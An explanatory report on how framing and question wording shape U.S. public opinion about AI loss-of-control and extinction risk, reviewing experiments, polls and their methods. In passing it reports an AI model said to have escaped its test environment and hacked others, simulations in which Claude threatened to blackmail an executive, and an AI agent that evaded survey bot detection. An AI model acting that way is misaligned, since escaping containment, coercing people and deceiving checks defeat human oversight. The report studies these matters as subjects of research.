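# How the public responds to different ways of describing the risk of losing control of AI

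## What a frame is and how its effect is measured

Campaigners, companies and officials warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in different terms. Some speak of human extinction, others of lost jobs or chatbots that harm children. Pollsters, political scientists and advocacy groups have studied how the public responds to each description, and whether changing the description changes anyone's mind. Most of their evidence comes from the United States.

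Suppose that companies build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks and act with little supervision. A speaker could describe the danger in any of these sentences:

- AI systems smarter than people could cause human extinction.
- AI systems could take over most paid work and leave millions of people without a job.
- Chatbots that nobody supervises could harm the children who confide in them.
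- A handful of companies could gain more power over daily life than any elected government.
- People could find themselves unable to correct AI systems or switch them off.

The last sentence comes closest to what researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes one aspect of it stand out. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguished the frame in a speaker's words from the frame in a listener's mind, meaning the considerations the listener treats as relevant. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame changes the listener's frame. For example, people's opinion of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear it described as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

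### Emphasis frames and equivalence frames

An equivalence frame states the same fact in different words. The best-known case, which Druckman describes, is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose A. Another group read about the same options in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die, and under B there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose A.

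Emphasis frames stress different aspects of an issue. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of families who lose their homes. A politician can stress the moral side (children lose their right to safe housing) or the economic side (shelters and emergency services cost more). Both statements may be true, and neither is a rewording of the other.

The five sentences about AI are also emphasis frames. They are not logically equivalent, since a person can accept the one about jobs and reject the one about extinction without contradiction. An equivalence frame for AI would describe the same risk as either "a 5% chance that AI causes extinction" or "a 95% chance that it does not". Brugman reports that about nine in ten frames in experiments on political communication are emphasis frames.

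Emphasis frames make experiments realistic, since politicians rarely argue by rewording a single number, but they also make the results harder to interpret. A message about jobs and a message about extinction differ in their facts, plausibility and familiarity. If the jobs message does better, it may be because it told people something they did not know, rather than because of its emphasis. Some scholars want researchers to give up emphasis frames for this reason. Brugman responds that equivalence frames have a similar flaw, because a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, hints at a personal view. The safest reading of any experiment on AI framing is that it tested particular texts, and that another writer's version of "the jobs frame" might do better or worse.

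### Reading a treatment effect

A framing experiment randomly assigns people to read different descriptions of an issue, then compares their answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ in age, politics and everything else only by chance. The treatment effect is the average difference in answers between people who saw a message and people who did not.

In a hypothetical experiment, people rate a proposal for stricter AI laws from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The control group, which reads nothing beforehand, averages 3.00, and the group that reads a message averages 3.25, so the treatment effect is 0.25 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the standardized effect is 0.25 / 1.0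 = 0.25.

An average rise of a quarter of a point doesn't show how many people the message won over. One reader in four may have moved up one point while the rest didn't move, or one in sixteen may have moved from 1 to 5. If all the movement was from "support" to "strongly support", nobody changed sides. Switching from "oppose" (2) to "support" (4) takes two points, so if no one moved down, at most one reader in eight can have switched. The two groups' answers also overlap heavily. If answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the message would score above a randomly chosen member of the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

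Larger groups give a more precise estimate of the effect. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.37. With 50 in each, it runs from about −0.14 to 0.64, which includes zero.

The invented figure is close to a real one. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested headlines about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In the United States in February 2024, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

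### Six study designs, ranked

Studies of AI messages differ in how well they can show that a message changed people's answers. A framing experiment with a control group does this best, followed by a question with randomized wording, a before-and-after study without a control group, a preference test between messages, a focus group and, last, a single poll.

Work by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi is a good model of a framing experiment. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant saw five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms (those already occurring or close at hand, such as bias and misinformation), five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ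 in subject but not in style.

The main weakness of this design is that it differs from ordinary life. People read the headlines because a researcher pays them to, and they usually answer straight away, before hearing any counterarguments. A large experiment that tests many hypotheses can also produce apparent effects by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests. In June 2024, one effect of the existential-risk headlines had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur 4% of the time if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, the p-value was 0.25.

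A question with randomized wording also assigns people at random, but instead of receiving a separate message, each half of the sample answers a different version of the question. Druckman cites a pair from the mid-1970s, when 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech but only about 22% would "forbid" it. The gap shows that wording affects answers, but not which figure, if either, is the public's real opinion. If the two versions differ in substance, the pollster has asked two different questions.

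In a before-and-after study, the same people answer the same question twice, with a message in between. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. They asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This design also shows how each person's answer changed, which a comparison of two separate groups cannot do. In this study, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers the second time. The audience had also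 chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its reaction is weak evidence of how people who would have stayed at home would respond.

A preference test asks people which messages they find compelling instead of measuring their opinions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time on October 20 and 21, 2025, and asked them to pick the most and the least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition (a format called MaxDiff). The scores are relative, so they don't show whether any of the messages would persuade people. Respondents are also forecasting their own reactions, and forecasts about persuasion have a poor record. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study of 172 campaign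 messages on 21 issues, in which people who work in politics guessed no better than laypeople. People may predict their own reactions better than consultants predict voters' reactions, but a preference test collects no data that could show whether they do.

Focus groups can show which words people use and what they find implausible, but they involve only a few people, who talk in front of one another, and usually have no comparison group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of American groups, in July and August 2026, whose members turned a dial to show their moment-by-moment reactions to a script. Between the rounds, the firm replaced warnings from AI executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim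 that AI is dehumanizing, and admitted that the subject sounds like science fiction. The new script made catastrophe seem more plausible, which Engagious attributes to the incident. That may well be right, but this comparison can't confirm it because several things changed at once and participants weren't randomly assigned.

A single poll ranks last for measuring a frame's effect because everyone answers the same question, so there is nothing to compare. Its results can also depend on details that a news report leaves out, such as earlier questions. Druckman cites an American example from around 1950 in which 36% of respondents would let Communist reporters into the country, but 73% would when first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. A single poll with a good sample is still the best way to learn how many people hold a view at a given moment.

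### Random and opt-in samples

For that purpose, a good sample is a random one. The pollster draws people by chance from a list that covers most of the population, such as residential addresses or telephone numbers. An opt-in panel, by contrast, consists of people who volunteered for online surveys. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compares three surveys of each kind, all of U.S. adults. The average error was about twice as large in the opt-in samples.

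Most research on AI attitudes uses non-random samples, which are less accurate. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of studies from 2014 to 2023. Of 112 studies, 18% had random samples. Another 39% recruited online and used quotas or weights to make the sample resemble the population, and 43% recruited online with no such correction.

Relying on volunteers distorts polls more than experiments. If volunteers worry about AI more than other people do, a poll of them will overstate public worry. In an experiment, random assignment spreads the worriers evenly across the groups, so the difference between the groups is still a fair estimate of the frame's effect on those volunteers. People who never join panels might react differently.

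Some panel members may not be who they claim to be. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a trade in which people abroad fill out surveys under false pretenses for money. It also describes an AI agent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that answered survey questions as a human would and evaded detection. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger AI poses to surveys. One member of Rothschild and Barari's group works for Prolific, the company through which Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants, and another used to advise it.

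### Belief, worry, support and action

Studies of AI messages measure at least four outcomes: belief that a risk is real, worry about it, support for a policy, and willingness to act. Readers can misinterpret even a sound experiment if they mistake one of these for another. Someone may believe that AI could end humanity but seldom think about it, or sign a petition for AI laws only because they dislike technology companies.

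Belief alone has several parts. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, but later decided that the question might combine likelihood and impact. They then asked separately about AI's capability to cause the outcome, the chance of it happening within ten years, and how significant it would be. They also measured support for a petition separately from signing one.

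The other outcomes do not always go together. Participants in Engagious' first round backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a message may win support for a law without frightening people. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Worry also differs from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name as important. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in which the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

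Action is the outcome campaigners most want, but researchers seldom measure it. Dreksler and colleagues used a database in which 88% of survey questions were about what people know or believe, 4% about feelings and 7% about behavior. They warn against inferring people's behavior from their knowledge or beliefs.

### Who runs the studies

Academics, polling companies, governments, think tanks and advocacy groups all study opinion on AI. Whoever pays for a study usually chooses the questions, the messages and the headline, and can decide what to publish. Trippenbach and two co-authors work for organizations that want the public to press for AI regulation. Soares helped measure the effect of a talk he gave himself, based on a book he co-wrote. Engagious calls its script in favor of AI the "opposition script". These interests are a reason to look at the full set of answers before the summary,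 though they don't make the numbers false.

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, polled U.S. voters in January 2026. Its report, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, says many Americans hate AI "with a visceral passion". In the poll itself, 36% called AI a big threat, 35% concerning, 21% intriguing and 8% exciting. Selective figures can mislead even when the pollster is neutral. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. Quoting only the first two figures would accurately show twice as many pessimists as optimists but leave out the largest group.

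Groups with a stake in the result can also run rigorous tests. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyzed 146 experiments in which U.S. campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The data came from the complete archive of one testing platform, including the failures. By contrast, readers of a single advocacy group's message test seldom know how many other messages the group tried.

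## How question wording changes what polls report

September 2026 was a month of alarming news about AI. A researcher left Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called on American companies to slow down together. Four U.S. polls from around that time show widespread worry:

- 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30.
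- About eight in ten adults wanted the U.S. government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on October 8. The pollster was AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the survey organization NORC.
- Most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18.
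- About two-thirds of adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Politico surveyed more than 2,000 people in September, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported the results.

Anyone looking for a smaller number can find one, sometimes in the same poll. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds between questions, because the questions allow different answers.

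### Rating a fear and choosing between fears

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. AI "used by humans" to harm humanity was the greater concern for 52% of respondents, and autonomous AI agents were for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

People who rate each concern separately can rate them all highly, whereas a choice between two concerns records only which is greater, however narrow the margin. Someone who would score human misuse at 9 out of 10 and autonomous agents at 8 counts among the 52%, so 33% is not the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI. Neither is 73%, because that question was about AI systems threatening human survival, and a person could say yes while thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot.

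The same thing happens when the competing fear is economic. The AP-NORC poll had people rate several government priorities, and about eight in ten rated human control as extremely or very important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said so of protecting workers. But when voters had to choose which worried them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, they leaned toward economic disruption, according to *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), published in July by the Foundation for American Innovation, a U.S. think tank.

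Ratings can separate popular goals from less popular ones. Only about half of AP-NORC's respondents gave the same high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, so people were not calling everything important. But ratings do not distinguish well among the most popular goals, because most people give each of them a high score.

A single survey can also produce majorities for both sides of an argument, so each side can accurately quote a result that supports it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers a survey of 2,000 U.S. adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Respondents read a description of "Expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems as good as skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and then judged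 reasons for and against developing it. 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, and 64% said the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% (83 + 64 − 100) must have endorsed both reasons.

Asking people to choose one threat from a list can make concern about the others look very low. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 U.S. adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. Someone who thought AI quite likely to end humanity would still pick nuclear war if they thought it more likely.

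### The alternative on offer

Support for a ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternative offered in a June 2026 poll. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers this online survey of 1,007 likely U.S. voters from opt-in panels, conducted on June 10 and 11. Respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of them (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. The institute interprets the 63% mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI, and the results support that reading.

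The descriptions of the options also matter, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives their full wording. The "ban" would temporarily make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the companies would face no new rules, a description that an opponent of regulation would not use. The standards option required guardrails to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control. People who want a ban often doubt that anyone knows how to build the second kind of guardrail, but the question was worded as if companies could. The 21% therefore measures support for a ban among people who had just read about an alternative that deals with the danger.

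The institute found a similar pattern with data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. When the choice was between keeping new data centers out of their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep them out. When the second option included guardrails on the AI systems, 38% would keep them out and 47% would allow them. The guardrails could include safety and security requirements, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and help for displaced workers. The results don't show which of these reduced opposition, or whether promising "rules" without details would have reduced it as much.

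A middle option has a similar effect on questions about pausing AI. According to Landymore, 48% of Politico's respondents agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause, while others preferred to continue building powerful AI for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Some people who back a pause in a two-way question would probably choose a slowdown if it were offered.

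When respondents to Bryson Gillette's poll rated each approach separately, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Many people must have supported both, though a government would have to pick one.

The table puts these figures side by side, along with one from Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey. All are from the United States.

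| Poll | What people could choose instead of halting | Share for halting |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Nothing in particular (they rated a pause by itself) | Just under 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Opposing a pause or staying neutral | 51% |
| Politico, September 2026, via Landymore | Continuing to build powerful AI | 48% |
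| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Only the two AI Policy Institute rows come from the same respondents. The other differences may also reflect the date, the sample or the kind of halt.

The 2023 figure shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of wording by comparing polls. YouGov had tested three versions of a question about pausing some AI research, and support ranged from 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities wrote a more neutral version, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause and that others disagreed. One of YouGov's versions had put the number of signatories at more than 1,000. Support in the Rethink Priorities poll was 51%, and Rethink Priorities suggests that the neutral wording may explain the drop. But one of YouGov's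 versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% of those respondents still supported a pause. The two organizations also recruited different people, which could account for some of the gap.

### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute presents eight of its questions as a test of whether support for federal oversight persists when the wording changes. Support ranged from 59% for government testing of AI models for national-security risks to 78% for mandatory standards rather than no regulation.

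These are different proposals, so wording alone doesn't explain the 19-point range. Two of the questions cover nearly the same policy in different formats. When people could support or oppose a formal safety review of advanced models, 65% supported it. When they had to choose between a formal review, like the one for new drugs, and light-touch oversight, 68% chose the review. The results differed by only three points, despite the change in format and the added comparison with drugs. Most of the range therefore probably comes from what each question proposed and what alternative it offered.

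The institute's method note mentions "split-sample experiments", another name for randomized wording. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that these eight questions were not split this way, since all 1,007 respondents answered seven of them and 1,006 answered the other. All 1,007 also answered both questions about the ban and both about keeping out data centers.

When every respondent answers every question, a difference between two answers can't come from a difference between two groups of people, but earlier questions can affect later ones. In the published order, six of the eight questions come before a set of statements about keeping AI under human control, and two come after. Support was between 59% and 69% in the first six, and 78% and 71% in the last two. The statements may have made people more favorable to regulation, or the last two proposals may just have been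 more attractive. The institute could have told these explanations apart by randomly assigning the wordings, or at least their order.

### Agreeing with a statement

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. People may do it because they are polite, are in a hurry, or have no view and assume the statement is reasonable. Pollsters can detect it by showing opposite statements to two random halves of a sample. Suppose 80% of one half agree that AI companies need more rules, and 45% of the other half agree that they need fewer. If everyone answered on content alone, the two shares would total at most 100%, apart from sampling error. They total 125%, so acquiescence accounts for at least 25 points.

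The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with three statements about control of AI, including one about an off switch, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. It included no reversed versions, so nobody can calculate how much of that agreement was acquiescence. One statement, which 84% agreed with, combined a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful with a demand that Congress ensure this risk is addressed. A person who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it has to accept or reject both, so the 84% doesn't measure how many people think the risk is serious.

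The statements also came without counterarguments, while each of the survey's support-or-oppose questions included an argument for each side. Support on those questions ranged from 55% to 71%. Acquiescence may explain part of the gap, and the missing counterarguments and different topics probably explain some of it too.

Questions without an agree-or-disagree format can also produce large majorities. The Quinnipiac poll asked whether people supported or opposed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% supported it while 9% opposed it. Acquiescence is a reason to distrust the exact size of an 84% result, but it doesn't turn a minority into a majority that large.

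On some questions the wording seems to matter little. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% called AI development "too fast." Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same result, with 63% of U.S. adults saying so between February 17 and 23. The two polls differ mainly in the other answers. Among AP-NORC's respondents, 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow, compared with 19% and 2% of Pew's. Another 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, a category missing from the AP-NORC figures that *Fortune* reports. People without a firm opinion may call the pace about right when they have no easy way to say that they don't know. YouGov (2026), which used another wording, found 71% for "too fast" between May 9 and 11.

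### How likely, and by when

Pollsters often combine several answers into a headline figure, which depends on the answers they include. Quinnipiac's 73% falls to 38% if only "very concerned" answers are counted. Politico's two-thirds includes everyone who saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. According to Landymore, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw very little risk or none. Landymore's title calls the majority "terrified", although the figures measure belief rather than worry. The Express Tribune's title for its article on the same poll, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is closer to what people answered.

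A stricter threshold gives a much smaller number. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered U.S. voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The magazine *The Argument* ran that poll from May 29 to June 3, before the September news, so opinion may have shifted by the time of Politico's poll. But asking about "likely" rather than "at least a moderate chance" could produce a large gap even if both polls had run on the same day.

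Few of these questions give a deadline. In 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. Without a deadline, someone who thinks AI might cause extinction in 500 years can answer "likely" along with someone who expects it by 2035. In the same month, Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The two polls are only loosely comparable because their answer options differed. The rise from 9% to 22% is firmer evidence that deadlines affect answers, since the period was the main thing that changed between those two questions.

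Rethink Priorities also tested whether people were hiding their views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. It asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, double the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some people may have understated their own fears or overestimated everyone else's, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its data can't show which.

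"Concerned" is even vaguer than "likely". Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. Quinnipiac asked whether respondents were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and someone can be concerned about a possibility while thinking it remote.

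### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Two polls from 2025 seem to disagree about whether Americans like AI. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and respondents split almost evenly, 42% to 41%. Pew asked how people felt about AI, and 50% were more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven tried to explain the difference. On October 30, 2025, it put the Ipsos question to 500 U.S. adults, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had in mind when answering. Most were thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, while others thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. A larger split was between people who considered only how AI affects individuals and the 36% who also considered its effects on society, such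 as jobs, privacy or the power of large companies. Among those who considered only individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among those who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven can't establish its conclusion that what people had in mind determined their answers, because it didn't randomly assign them to think about themselves or about society, and it interviewed them only after they had answered. Someone who already disliked AI may have cited jobs and privacy to explain their answer. Second Raven also didn't ask the Pew question, so it has no data on what people picture when they report being concerned. Its overall result, 50% to 20%, doesn't match the Ipsos split it set out to explain.

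Another, simpler explanation of the contrast between Ipsos and Pew is that people can believe AI products do more good than harm and still be more worried than excited about where the technology is going.

A later result fits poorly with the idea that people are positive about AI when they think about their own lives. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, and 53% expected more harm than good while 34% expected more good than harm. This doesn't refute the idea, because the poll came eleven months later and asked a different question. Familiarity with AI also doesn't guarantee approval. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the underlying report, notes that using a tool is different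 from trusting it fully.

Defining AI in a poll question can reduce ambiguity, but the definition may itself change the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of U.S. adults expected it to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities survey a few months later, 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine something hostile, although its own survey also offered more answer options and used a different sample. Bryson Gillette gave respondents much longer definitions. Before judging "Superhuman AI", they read that many researchers think it could follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Their answers show what people think after a short briefing rather than what the public thinks without one, though they may be more useful to a legislator than reactions to the bare word "AI".

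### Concern and salience

All of these questions mention AI, and people express concern when prompted this way. But AI has usually had low salience. In the five-country survey of June 2025, for example, the public ranked it below several other problems.

Polls in 2023 already showed a gap between concern about extinction and daily worry about AI. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all. People's daily worry was better predicted by whether they expected AI to do more harm than good than by whether they believed it would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses and social disruption may be easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

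In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters held the belief without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2% who held it and put AI in their top two. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding makes this estimate rough, but belief in extinction seems to have had little to do with treating AI as a priority.

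Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is too strong. A question about the top two issues doesn't distinguish an issue ranked third from one ranked last. Voters may also rank issues by what they expect politicians to fix, or by what affects them this year. Still, a candidate who saw only the answers to the extinction question would badly overestimate how many votes the subject could change at that time.

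The poll also predates the September warnings, so AI may have risen in the rankings since. In the AI Policy Institute's survey the following week, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. AI can also matter in elections through related issues such as data centers, which were prominent in major midterm races by October, according to *Fortune*. A voter who opposes a data center nearby may not list "AI" as a top issue.

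## What extinction and catastrophe messages change

Campaigners who warn that AI could end humanity want people to believe it and to demand that governments act. Experiments show that even a few headlines can make catastrophe seem more possible. There is less evidence that such messages build support for particular policies.

### Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe

The strongest evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi. Their first experiment, in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, produced the 0.28-point rise in AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe, on a five-point scale. On June 13, they repeated the test with 4,800 new participants, also Americans, and the difference was 0.25 points. Both results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. Because the effect was nearly the same size in a new and larger sample, it is unlikely to be a fluke.

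In June, they also measured capability on a scale from 1 to 10, and the headlines raised the average by 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the scale's nine-point range, a smaller effect than 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 6% of the range. The ten-point result was also no longer statistically significant after the correction. The headlines probably shifted opinion, but by so little that the choice of scale can determine whether a large experiment detects the change.

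Extinction did not become people's main worry about AI. In June, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and they thought the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm, if they occurred, as about equal. The impact ratings are hard to take literally, since human extinction would presumably matter more than misinformation. Some people may have given extinction a low score because they couldn't take it seriously, or rated immediate harms so high that the scale left little room to rate extinction higher.

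### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics object to extinction warnings whether or not they persuade anyone. They argue that talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis and cite a 2023 essay by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, who urged people to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". Critics also argue that the distraction benefits technology companies.

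If the hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms as less serious than the control group does. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed ratings of immediate harms in all three experiments. The May experiment had 3,000 participants, half of them American and half British.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Date (2024) | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Corrected p-value |
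|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

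Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, though only the first is statistically significant after the correction. Reading about one danger may have made AI seem more dangerous in general.

The exception is the May result for impact. Its corrected p-value of 0.051 is so close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 that missing it is not a good reason to dismiss the result. But the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June estimate's uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a drop as large as 0.42. A real drop in Britain, or for particular harms, remains possible because, unlike in June, half of the May participants were British and each May participant rated only one statement about immediate harms.

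Even a real drop in ratings might not mean that extinction messages distract people from other harms. After reading about the end of humanity, a person may rate biased hiring as less significant by comparison without caring about it any less.

These experiments are good evidence against one version of the hypothesis, in which extinction headlines make individuals less concerned about present harms. But newsrooms and legislatures also have limited attention. A legislature that spends a month on extinction has one less month for deepfakes, even if every voter rates both as serious. Separate ratings of each harm can't detect this trade-off. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes in their first two experiments, but their published test of the hypothesis relies on the ratings.

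### Eight pages instead of five headlines

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave one group of Americans seven or eight pages of warnings from three published texts. One was a report on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Another was a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google and spoke out about the danger. The third was Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

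Participants joined through Prolific between January and May 2026, answered questions before and after reading, and took a comprehension test. Of the 815 who passed, 97 read the warnings. The others read neutral explanations of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (software that suggests things to watch or buy).

Among the 97, opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the observed answers would be if the message had an effect than if it had none. They count anything above 10 as strong evidence. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and 147,324 for AI's effect on society. The second figure means that the message almost certainly had some effect, but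 it doesn't measure how large that effect was.

Answering the same kind of question twice can't explain these declines, because the groups that read neutral texts became slightly more positive about AI's social impact and more confident in safety testing.

The result for belief in loss of control is harder to interpret. The Bayes factor was 0.68, which is inconclusive. Average agreement that humans may lose control fell by 0.14 points, even though participants had read several pages about AI getting out of hand. The likely reason is that the questions changed. Before reading, participants judged three statements, including that AI can influence people's opinions and that people may rely on it too much. Afterwards they judged three different, more alarming statements, including that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Someone could become more worried and still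 agree less with the second set.

The neutral groups help here because they answered the same two sets of questions. Their agreement fell further:

| What the group read | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of catastrophe | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
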